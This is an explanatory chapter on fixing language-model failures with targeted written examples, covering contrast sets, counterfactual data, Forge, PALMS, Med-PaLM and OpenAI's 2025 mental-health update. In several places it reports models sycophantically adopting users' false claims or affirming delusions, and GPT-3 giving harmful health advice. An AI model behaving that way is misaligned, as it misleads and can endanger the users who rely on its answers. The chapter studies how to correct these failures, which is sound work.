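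Current models show a similar trade-off without special training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* measured how often models changed their answers when a user suggested a different one. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the source was described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the suggestions it had good reason to accept. Training examples meant to reduce sycophancy therefore need to include cases where the user is right.

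### A family of four examples

The mile case needs at least four examples. All four below are invented.

| Case | User's message | Target answer | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure | "A mile is 1.8 kilometres. How many kilometres is a ten-mile walk?" | "A mile is about 1.6 kilometres, not 1.8, so a ten-mile walk is about 16 kilometres." | Using whatever figure the user gives |
| A look-alike | "A mile is 1.6 kilometres. How many kilometres is a ten-mile walk?" | "A ten-mile walk is about 16 kilometres." | Correcting every user who states a figure |
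| A boundary case | "In my board game, a mile is 1.8 kilometres. How many kilometres is a ten-mile walk?" | "In your game, a ten-mile walk is 18 kilometres." | Correcting whenever "mile" and "1.8" appear together |
| Distractions | "I've led walks for twenty years, and on Sunday I'm taking 14 people to the coast. We leave at 9.30 and stop for lunch at one. A mile is 1.8 kilometres, so how many kilometres is our ten-mile route?" | "Your route is about 16 kilometres, because a mile is about 1.6 kilometres rather than 1.8." | Correcting only short messages that open with the false figure |

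The first two prompts differ by one digit, which alone determines whether the answer should begin "A mile" or "A ten-mile". The model therefore has to choose within the first few words whether to make a correction. From these two examples alone, though, it could learn to make a correction whenever 1.8 appears. The board game example prevents this by using 1.8 in a rule the user is making up rather than in a claim about the world. A writer could also use nautical miles, which are 1.852 kilometres long.

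The last example puts the false figure near the end of a longer message, among numbers irrelevant to the question. Its answer also gives the result before the correction, so the model doesn't learn to start every correction with the same words. The user's twenty years of experience may be the least important distraction. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a bare statement of the user's opinion made models agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner or an advanced student of the subject changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model.

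The writer should check that the model gives the right length for a mile when the prompt doesn't suggest a different one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model has shown that it knows the answer under a neutral prompt. If the model doesn't know the answer, an example meant to correct sycophancy also has to teach it a fact.

A model can still learn many shortcuts from four examples. All of them involve ten miles, and the only prompt whose answer accepts a false figure mentions a game. The writer needs more families of examples with different facts, such as the date of a treaty or the boiling point of a liquid, and different boundary cases, such as a novel or a "suppose that" question. Some should include information that only the user has. If the user says the route is twelve miles long, the model should accept that figure.

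### Contrast sets as tests

Researchers first used such families mainly to test models. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small changes to examples from existing test sets, usually changing the correct answer. The experts were language researchers who knew each dataset well and in most cases had created it. They listed the abilities the dataset was meant to test, then wrote changes aimed at those abilities. In a dataset about the order of events, for example, one expert changed "once" to "before" in the phrase "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", which reversed the order.

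The experts wrote 5,856 new examples for ten datasets. Most took one to three minutes each, so a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours. Examples for a grammar task took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences could be changed in the right way and the experts had to re-annotate the grammar afterwards. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing, except in a few early trials, because the examples will then reflect that model's quirks. A writer correcting one model has to look at its failures during diagnosis, but the advice is still useful when writing the final test.

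The table shows five of the ten results. Scores are percentages, and the last column gives consistency, Gardner and colleagues' term for the share of sets in which the model got the original and every altered version right.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Altered examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no from a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
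| DROP | Answer questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English | Find what a phrase such as "with great urgency" modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The altered examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the examples scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the altered versions than on the originals.

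Consistency is particularly useful for the mile family. A model that corrects every figure gets the failure and the distraction case right, and a model that accepts every figure gets the look-alike and the boundary case right. Both score 50 per cent on accuracy, which looks like partial success, but zero on consistency. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model has learned the right rule. Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't confirm that no faults remain, because nobody can write every neighbouring case.

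They kept these examples out of training. A model trained on similar examples could score well by learning patterns in the experts' changes, without gaining the ability being tested. Anyone who uses families for both training and testing should therefore write the test families separately, with different facts and preferably a different writer.

### Counterfactually augmented data

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones. The workers had to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" to a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. The word "thriller" stayed, so a model trained on both versions can't use the genre to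 guess the opinion.

The final training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each. Workers spent about five minutes revising each review and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2 per cent. Workers also revised sentence pairs for natural language inference, which gave 6,664 new training pairs. The whole project cost $10,778, including paying other workers to check the sentence pairs.

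The revised reviews exposed a weakness in BERT, and training on them largely corrected it. BERT, trained on 3,400 original reviews, scored 90.2 per cent on original test reviews and 86.1 per cent on revised ones. After training on the same number of reviews, half of them revisions, it scored 88.5 and 95.1 per cent. Its accuracy also rose from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon reviews and from 79.3 to 82.9 per cent on Twitter posts. The researchers then added the 1,707 revisions to 19,000 original reviews, so that revisions made up about 8 per cent of the training examples. BERT's accuracy on revised reviews rose from 88.3 to 93.9 per cent, and its accuracy on originals stayed at 93.2 per cent.

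The sentence pairs gave more direct evidence that revisions can remove a shortcut. Crowd workers who write hypotheses tend to use different words for different labels, so a model can often predict the label without the premise. A small model given only the hypotheses scored 60 per cent after training on 8,300 original pairs. After training on the same number of pairs, most of them revised, it scored 44 per cent, not far above the 35 per cent from always choosing the most common label.

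Gardner and colleagues had experts revise the same 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had revised. A BERT model with the same set-up as Kaushik and colleagues' scored 84.2 per cent on the experts' revisions, while theirs scored 88.3 per cent on the crowd workers' revisions. The experts' changes were apparently harder for BERT to detect, but the comparison is rough because the scores come from separate training runs. The scores also don't show which revisions would be better for training.

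### Why the edits often failed to generalise

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares the sentence pairs with a control dataset. Huang and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and their crowd-written revisions, and another on 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source. The model trained on the revisions did no better on MNLI, which has more varied texts. Adding the revisions to the 1,700 originals did help, but adding ordinary examples helped just as much.

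On the "and false is not true" challenge set, RoBERTa scored lower after training on the revised data than after training on the ordinary pairs, or even on the 1,700 originals alone. A lack of variety may have been part of the cause, because a revision repeats most of its original. The revised set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang, Liu and Bowman concluded that if editing an example takes as long as writing one, as other researchers had found, there was no obvious reason to pay crowd workers for edits under the existing instructions.

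Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation. The method removes shortcuts by cancelling out whatever the edit leaves unchanged, but some of those unchanged features may be useful. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a useful feature $x$ has the average value $y\mu$ in ordinary data. The average of $yx$ is then $\mu$, so the feature helps to predict the label. An edit to some other part of the text flips the label and leaves $x$ as it was. Over the originals and the edited copies together, the average becomes

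$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu) = 0,$$

and a simple linear model learns to ignore $x$. In one of their examples, a worker changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". If all edits change the verb, the model learns to look at verbs and may miss a change from two children to three. Joshi and He show that in this linear setting, the edits can leave a model worse off than no edits at all if the edited features carry too little of the information about the label.

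To test this on RoBERTa, they sorted the crowd workers' edits by type. Each training set had 1,400 examples. Half were edits of a single type, except in the ordinary set, which had no edits. The table gives accuracy on test examples made with each type of edit.

| Training set | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75% | 75% | 69% | 74% |
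| Words replaced | 80% | 69% | 66% | 70% |
| Words inserted | 68% | 79% | 55% | 66% |
| Phrases replaced | 77% | 76% | 67% | 71% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14 points. Training on replacements of whole phrases did less harm, probably because this category includes many kinds of change. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. For the mile case, this suggests that fifty families with varied wording and boundaries would teach more than two hundred that change only the figure.

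On the inference task, edited examples beat ordinary ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 of them. With the full set, the edits made little difference to BERT, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 73.8 per cent with ordinary examples and 70.0 per cent with edited ones.

The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Hypotheses containing "not" or "no" were already more likely to be contradictions in the original data, and the workers, who had not been told to avoid this pattern, increased the imbalance. On MNLI examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction, training on the edited data gave 55.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.3 per cent for ordinary data.

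These criticisms apply most strongly to edits by people who don't know which shortcut to remove. Min and colleagues had a specific target when they swapped subjects and objects, and BERT improved on other constructions too. Huang, Liu and Bowman themselves suggested that expert guidance might help crowd workers target known shortcuts, but did not test the idea.

Later work on review classification supports using more varied revisions and adding them in moderate amounts. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write looser revisions that changed more of the text while staying close to the original. In some settings, these improved sentiment classifiers more than people's minimal edits did. In *CREST* (2023), adding model-written revisions equal to 4 per cent of the IMDb dataset improved accuracy on every outside test set, and by more than the human-written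 revisions did. At 85 per cent, accuracy on these tests began to fall, although it rose again when every review had a revision.

Most of this research uses classifiers. *CoCoGEC* (2026), a study of grammar correction, notes that much less research covers tasks where the model generates text, and that indiscriminate synthetic data can make grammar correction worse. In free text, changing one fact may require changes throughout the answer, so the classifier results are only a rough guide to chat models.

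### Variants generated from a failed case

Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, automate a similar approach for current models. Their system, Forge, uses a language model to assign each failed attempt to a known failure mode or define a new one. In one case, an agent told to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on Spotify missed some because it read only the first page of results. A task on the payment service Venmo failed for the same reason. Forge grouped the two failures and left the service names out of the description, so that new examples could cover the same mistake elsewhere.

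It then generates four kinds of variant. One failure came from a question about the actor who played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future*. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key required his full name, Michael Andrew Fox. Forge produced these variants:

- A positive variant needs the same correction in a new setting. It asks for the full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black*.
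- A negative variant looks similar but does not need the correction. It gives Whoopi Goldberg's birth name and asks for her professional name.
- A boundary variant changes the one condition that matters. It keeps the clues about Fox but asks for the name he uses professionally.
- A stress variant adds distractions. It asks for the musician Prince's full name and includes articles about other people called Prince.

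The mile family already contains three of these variant types, and an example with a false treaty date would add the positive one. Without negative and boundary variants, a model might learn to give full names everywhere.

One GPT-5.5 agent writes the variants and another checks them. Both can use tools such as a Wikipedia search. The checker judges separately whether each example is correct and whether it tests the intended failure in the intended way. Of 270 attempts on four benchmarks, 234 passed and 11 had formatting or output errors. The checker rejected the other 25, nine for incorrect content, seven for not testing the failure as intended, and nine for both.

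Forge mainly uses the variants to improve a model's instructions rather than its parameters. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 64.2 per cent when Forge searched for better instructions. Adding examples based on randomly chosen training questions lowered the score to 62.4. Examples based on recorded failures raised it to 68.2, and the four types of variant raised it to 72.2. Since the random examples lowered the score, the gain did not come just from having more data.

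Another experiment trained the model with reinforcement learning, so the variants supplied questions and answer keys rather than text to imitate. Yuan and Qian compared training on the original data with training on the same data plus Forge's examples, for 100 steps each.

| Benchmark | Original examples | Added variants | Score without variants | Score with variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions needing several sources) | 100 | 80 | 57% | 65% |
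| FiNER-139 (labels for financial figures) | 200 | 93 | 69% | 73% |
| LawBench (criminal charges from case facts) | 200 | 88 | 43% | 51% |

All three scores rose, but each test had only 100 questions and Yuan and Qian used a single random seed, so the 4-point gain means four more correct answers in one run. Fewer than a hundred variants may be enough to help a current model, but because the experiment had no control with randomly generated examples, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the four types.

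### The writer's brief

A written brief, like the guidelines that OpenAI's researchers drew up for GPT-3, settles the difficult cases before anyone starts writing examples. For the mile failure, it might say:

- Desired behaviour: when a user states a false fact in passing and asks for something that depends on it, give the correct fact and use it in the answer.
- Scope: include only facts that the model gives correctly when asked directly. Cover at least ten subjects, and vary the length of the message, the position of the false claim and the form of the request, with both questions and instructions.
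- Exceptions: accept true claims, fictional or hypothetical rules, and facts about the user's own life or plans. Write at least one of these for every correction.
- Style: correct the fact in one sentence without scolding, thanking or apologising. Give a reason only if it helps the user, and vary the opening words.
- Check: have someone else answer each prompt before reading the target answer.

Writers will probably take longest to agree on the exceptions, where the model should accept a user's claim. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that a false answer swayed most models nearly as often when a user reported it as a tool's result as when the tool returned it. If a user says a phone app gave the length of a mile as 1.8 kilometres, the model should still correct the figure, because that length is fixed, but it should usually accept the app's report of today's temperature.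 A brief that only covers resisting false claims doesn't distinguish between these cases, so two writers could reasonably give opposite answers.

The second reader should judge correctness and purpose separately, as Forge's checker does. Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers judge the label of each revised sentence pair, settled disagreements themselves and discarded about 9 per cent of the data. In the mile family, a reader who answers "16 kilometres" to the board game question has found an ambiguity, because the writer never specified that the walk takes place in the game. The writer should change the question to "How many kilometres is a ten-mile walk in the game?" and make the matching change in the other prompts, so that the extra words don't become a new shortcut.

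## Three corrections followed from start to finish

Most of the experiments described so far used classifiers, or examples that programs and models had generated. In the three projects below, people wrote whole answers for a large language model. OpenAI tried this on GPT-3 in 2021, Google built a medical model this way in 2022, and clinicians wrote answers for an update to ChatGPT in October 2025. All three models improved, but the evidence that the written answers caused the improvement is much clearer in some cases than in others.

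### PALMS: 80 answers for GPT-3

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so its answer to a question could resemble anything that might follow that question on the internet. When asked "How should I treat cancer?", the largest version recommended lots of meat and fat and warned that oncologists almost certainly had no training in nutrition. Solaiman and Dennison tried to correct answers like this with a small set of written examples in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021).

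Solaiman and Dennison first chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote a position statement for each, with reasons mostly from US law and UN human rights guidelines. On health, the model should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatments, and it should oppose alternative medicine as a substitute for medical treatment. On human characteristics, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They took an American view because it was the one they felt able to represent, and they did not present these positions as universal.

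Next they wrote 80 questions for the training mixture. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, for example "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" The other 10, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", came from categories in which the model had done badly at first. The initial plan was for 70 examples, so these 10 were probably added during the project's one round of revision.

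For each of the 10, Solaiman and Dennison outlined the answer and a professional writer composed it. The outlines left much to the writer. For example, the outline for "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" treats this as a medical question and recommends referring the user to a licensed professional. The writer noticed the more important problem, that the user might be in danger. The writer's answer never mentions the scar. It urges the user to contact someone they trust and gives the number of a US domestic violence hotline.

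The broad questions had no outlines, but Solaiman and Dennison checked those answers against the position statements and changed them where necessary. A style guide required encyclopedic answers with no first person, no anecdotes and a simplified version in the opening sentence. They hired the writer after a failed first attempt, in which one of them wrote the answers herself. The fine-tuned model's answers were no better than the ones it had learned from.

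They fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the questions and answers without the outlines. The loss included the question's tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_m$, at a tenth of the weight of the answer's tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

$$L(\theta) = -0.1\sum_{s=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(x_s \mid x_1, \dots, x_{s-1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

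Each model went through the 80 examples twice. The largest took four examples per update, so its entire correction consisted of 40 updates.

For the test, Solaiman and Dennison wrote five new questions in each category and generated three answers to each question. Three people scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position statement, without knowing which model had produced it. The table gives the average scores for the largest model.

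| Category | Original GPT-3 | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
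| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The subjects of the targeted examples may partly explain why the gains were uneven. Solaiman and Dennison published five of the 10 examples. Two of those ask what makes a person beautiful or likeable, and that category improved most. None of the five is about terrorism or sexual activity, the two categories that improved least. This is only suggestive, since the five unpublished examples may have covered those two categories. The model wasn't just repeating its training answers, because 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training data.

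Some of the fine-tuned model's answers were still bad. When a test question described a teacher abusing a child, the original GPT-3 defended the teacher. The fine-tuned model identified the abuse and suggested people to tell, including the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

Good writing on any subject might have improved the model, so Solaiman and Dennison also trained models on a control dataset of 100 passages from books and Wikipedia articles, similar in length to the written answers. On an automated measure, these models were less toxic than the original models but more toxic than those trained on the 80 answers. The control passages weren't questions and answers, so some of the difference between the two sets of trained models may have come from practice in answering questions rather than from the positions the answers took.

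The examples worked best on the largest models. The largest original model was the most toxic of the eight, while its fine-tuned version was the least toxic. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model was drawing on similar text from its pretraining, which would make this another case of an unused ability. In the conference version, they add that the method may therefore have difficulty with cultures under-represented in the pretraining data.

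The largest model kept most of its other abilities. Its score changed by less than one percentage point on 11 of 18 tests, and the biggest change was a 2.1-point drop in six-digit addition. But 13 of the tests were arithmetic, and none checked for overcorrection, such as hedging on a question that only sounds sensitive.

In another test, Solaiman and Dennison did find new biases. They generated 800 continuations of sentences such as "People would describe her as" and recorded the most common descriptive word for each social group. After the training, the largest model's word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood", an apparent reference to Islamism, to "Heterosexual". Its word for Black people changed from "Combed" to "Political". One of the smaller fine-tuned models produced "Intelligence" for Jewish people. Solaiman and Dennison count all three of the later words as new biases. Two of the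 small models, including the one that produced "Intelligence", still associated Muslims with terrorism.

The researchers had chosen the dataset's size by fine-tuning the largest model on increasing numbers of answers they had written themselves. They measured whether the output had correct punctuation, was a suitable length and answered the question at all, and the results mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. Sixty is therefore a rough estimate of how many examples GPT-3 needed to learn the form of an answer, not how many it needed to learn a position on beauty or terrorism.

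Solaiman and Dennison probably trained a model on the 70 broad examples before they added the 10 targeted ones, but they published no ratings for that model. The ratings after fine-tuning reflect all 80 examples, so they don't show how much the targeted ones contributed.

### Med-PaLM: clinicians' answers and a learned prompt

Solaiman and Dennison wondered whether putting their examples in the prompt would have worked as well as fine-tuning, but the examples were too long for GPT-3's context window. Google's Med-PaLM used an approach between the two, in which training changed a prompt but not the model's weights.

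The starting point was Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that Google had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. It correctly answered 67.6 per cent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, a record at the time. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) also had clinicians rate its answers to the public's health questions. Only 61.9 per cent of those answers agreed with the scientific consensus, even though the prompt included examples that clinicians had helped to choose.

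Singhal and colleagues drew questions at random from three collections of the public's health questions. Five clinicians in the US and the UK, with experience in primary care, surgery, internal medicine and paediatrics, wrote answers. The clinicians then removed questions they felt unable to answer ideally, for instance because the necessary information wasn't known. This left 65 examples, although the preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), reports 40.

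Nobody had selected questions that Flan-PaLM got wrong, so the examples targeted a kind of question rather than a specific failure mode. Dropping the hardest questions also removed some that could have shown the model how to tell a user that medicine has no answer yet.

Fine-tuning the whole model would have been expensive, so Singhal and colleagues trained a learned prompt. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A learned prompt is a series of such lists that training adjusts directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words. Med-PaLM's learned prompt, $P$, has 100 lists of 18,432 numbers each, or 1.84 million parameters in total. It comes before the ordinary written instructions and sample answers, $h$, and the user's question, $x$. Training looks for the $P$ that minimises

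$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid P, h, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

while the model's own parameters, $\theta$, stay fixed. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with something else to adjust. Anyone who removes $P$ gets the original Flan-PaLM back, which isn't true of the parameter changes in PALMS.

Training took 200 updates of 32 examples each, which repeated each of the 65 examples about 100 times. A clinician then ranked the answers that different versions of the model gave to a few held-out questions, and the researchers kept the best version. They used a clinician's ranking because automated measures may not match people's judgement of long answers.

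The final test used 140 questions that were not among the training examples. One panel of clinicians wrote answers, and a different panel of nine rated those answers and the models' without knowing the source. Only one clinician rated each answer. Five people without medical training also judged how helpful the answers were.

| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
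| Agreed with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omitted important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained incorrect or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Showed correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Were helpful, according to non-experts | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The improvement in recall is good evidence that Flan-PaLM already contained knowledge that its answers left out. Its parameters were the same before and after, and 65 answers could hardly have supplied the facts for 140 different questions. A preliminary experiment in the preprint supports this. The researchers trained a learned prompt for medical exams, again with examples from five clinicians, and the model scored 67.2 per cent on the licensing questions, about the same as before. So the examples seem to have improved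 the model's explanations for the public without adding to its medical knowledge.

However, the share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate material rose from 16.1 to 18.7 per cent. That is a difference of about four answers and could easily be chance, but Med-PaLM clearly got no closer to the clinicians' 1.4 per cent. As Singhal and colleagues suggest, the examples may have taught it to give more detailed answers, which leave out less but can contain more mistakes.

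Google soon replaced the learned prompt with ordinary fine-tuning. To make Med-PaLM 2, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a newer model, PaLM 2, on 193,000 exam questions and only 64 examples from the three collections of public health questions. They repeated the 64 examples until these made up 25 per cent of the training mixture, so each appeared about 1,000 times as often as the average exam question. They found these proportions by trial and error.

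Physicians judged the risk of harm to be low for 90.6 per cent of Med-PaLM 2's answers to questions designed to provoke harmful or biased answers, compared with 79.4 per cent of Med-PaLM's. The base model and the rest of the training data also differed between the two models, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning on clinicians' answers works better than using them to learn a prompt.

More recently, medical experts have been writing grading criteria as well as answers. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) describes HealthBench, an OpenAI test with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. Researchers now use some of these criteria to train models. *MetaRubric* (2026) begins reinforcement learning with the physicians' criteria and point values, and keeps the hardest conversations for testing.

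Experts can also correct criteria they didn't write. In *ClinAlign* (2026), reinforcement learning on automatically drafted criteria brought large gains, and training on versions doctors had edited brought larger ones. The edits probably helped by removing ambiguities and mistakes. However, criteria generated from general principles were about as good as the edited ones, and the developers could produce many more of them. Adding criteria for 16,872 medical questions from real users improved results further. The experts' work may be most useful here as a source of principles that a model can apply to new questions.

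### ChatGPT and conversations about mental health

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) covers three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. One fault OpenAI wanted to prevent was affirming delusional beliefs, which resembles the failure in the mile example but has far more serious consequences.

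OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing such conversations and the responses it did and didn't want. They serve the same purpose as the position statements in PALMS. In one published example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a calming exercise, suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line, and asks what feels most frightening. A writer focused only on correcting the false belief might have left out everything else.

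These conversations make up a small share of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Because ordinary traffic contains too few such conversations for reliable measurement, OpenAI also built challenge sets from conversations in which a model was especially likely to respond badly.

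More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries, and each did one or more of four jobs:

- writing ideal responses to prompts about mental health
- analysing the model's responses from a clinical point of view
- rating the safety of responses from different models
- giving general guidance and feedback

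Therefore, 170 is not the number of people who wrote answers. OpenAI also did not say in its announcement how many answers there were or how it used them in training.

OpenAI measured the result in three ways.

| Area | Reduction in undesired responses, according to experts | Automated compliance score, before and after | Estimated reduction in non-compliant responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
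| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The experts compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, using more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Their figures therefore reflect both the October update and any differences between GPT-4o and the first version of GPT-5. The other two columns compare the updated GPT-5 with that first version.

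The automated scores come from more than 1,000 conversations in each area. When the score rose from 27 to 92 per cent, the share of non-compliant responses fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent. OpenAI estimates a much smaller reduction of 65 per cent in real use, but the two figures need not agree because the test conversations were deliberately difficult. OpenAI used the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows that the model learned OpenAI's definition of a good response. Deciding whether that definition is right requires separate clinical judgement.

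The experts provided some of that judgement, but they belonged to the same network as the people who had written ideal responses. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Written answers are harder to standardise in this field than in the mile example because qualified people can disagree about the right response.

The estimates for real use are closest to what OpenAI wanted to know, but they depend on finding very rare conversations, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change them significantly. The 65 per cent figure for self-harm and suicide also reflects other safeguards, because OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during the same period. None of the three measurements separates the effect of the clinicians' written answers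 from the rest of the work.

### Clinical tests from outside OpenAI

Some researchers outside OpenAI have developed their own tests. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Spring Health, a mental health company. Clinicians wrote descriptions of ten users with different levels of suicide risk. One model plays each user in five conversations with the chatbot being tested, and another judges whether the chatbot detects the risk, asks about it directly, takes appropriate action, responds supportively and avoids encouraging harm.

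In early trials, GPT-5 received more of the top ratings than Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet. But a different model played the user for each chatbot, so the three did not face the same conversations. The judge was also too lenient. Fifteen clinicians rated a set of conversations, and the judge agreed with them only 41 per cent of the time on how well the chatbot had asked about risk. Agreement was highest on supportiveness, at 60 per cent. The judge and a clinician both gave the top rating in 162 cases, but in another 143 the judge gave the top rating when the clinician saw a missed opportunity or a neutral response.

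That judge was an early version, and OpenAI's automated scoring may be better. The result is still a good reason to check automated scores against clinicians' ratings before relying on them. The clinicians' ratings were also inconsistent, and Belli and colleagues planned to train the clinicians together before the next round.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), forty clinicians and three trainees played fictional clients. They put prepared statements into their own words, each expressing one risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past stay in a psychiatric hospital. A full conversation had seven such statements, in an order that varied between clients. After each response, the participant recorded whether the model had recognised the risk, shown concern, encouraged the user to seek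 support, named a specific service and invited further discussion.

The participants rated 829 responses from OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data is public. As the user revealed more risk factors, the model became less likely to invite further discussion. Judd and colleagues warn that a person in distress may feel dismissed and stop looking for help.

Targeted examples could easily cause a model to withdraw whenever a user mentions suicide. This may happen if every training answer gives a hotline number and then closes the conversation. OpenAI's published example avoids this by ending with a question. A test that only checks for a hotline number would miss the problem.

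Neither study compared ChatGPT before and after the October update, so they can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's figures. Judd and colleagues' method could test those figures if clinicians gave the same statements to both versions and rated the responses without knowing which version produced each one.

### What caused the improvements

Med-PaLM gives the clearest evidence that training on a few dozen written answers can change a model's behaviour. The underlying model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the learned prompt. But this result doesn't show that clinicians had to write the answers. Flan-PaLM often left out important information, and detailed answers by a careful medical journalist might have corrected that too. To test this, Singhal and colleagues would have needed to train a second prompt on non-clinicians' answers to the same questions.

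The control dataset in PALMS shows that the 80 answers had an effect beyond that of well-written text in general, but those answers combined a question-and-answer format, an encyclopedic style and a set of positions. Even the 70 broad answers had to be consistent with those positions, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the 10 targeted ones. Rating a model trained only on the 70 broad answers would have shown what the other 10 added.

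Of the three corrections, the ChatGPT update is the most relevant to current practice, but it is the least informative about the effect of written answers because clinicians also helped define good responses and evaluate the model. Either contribution could have mattered more than the answers they wrote. OpenAI could measure the answers' effect by training an otherwise identical version without them and having clinicians rate both.

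## Specialists, crowd workers and models as authors

Most research on authorship, like the work on Med-PaLM, leaves open whether experts had to write the examples. Researchers often show that experts produce harder or cleaner examples, but such examples don't guarantee a better model. A developer needs to know whether a model trained on them does better on a held-out test, meaning one whose content played no part in writing the examples.

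### Linguists guiding crowd workers

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) evaluated both the data and the models trained on it. Crowd workers wrote hypotheses for natural language inference in three groups of 30 to 37. The baseline group had ordinary instructions. A second group had instructions that linguists revised every week. A third had the same help plus a chatroom where workers could question the linguists. Each group wrote 3,500 examples a week for five weeks.

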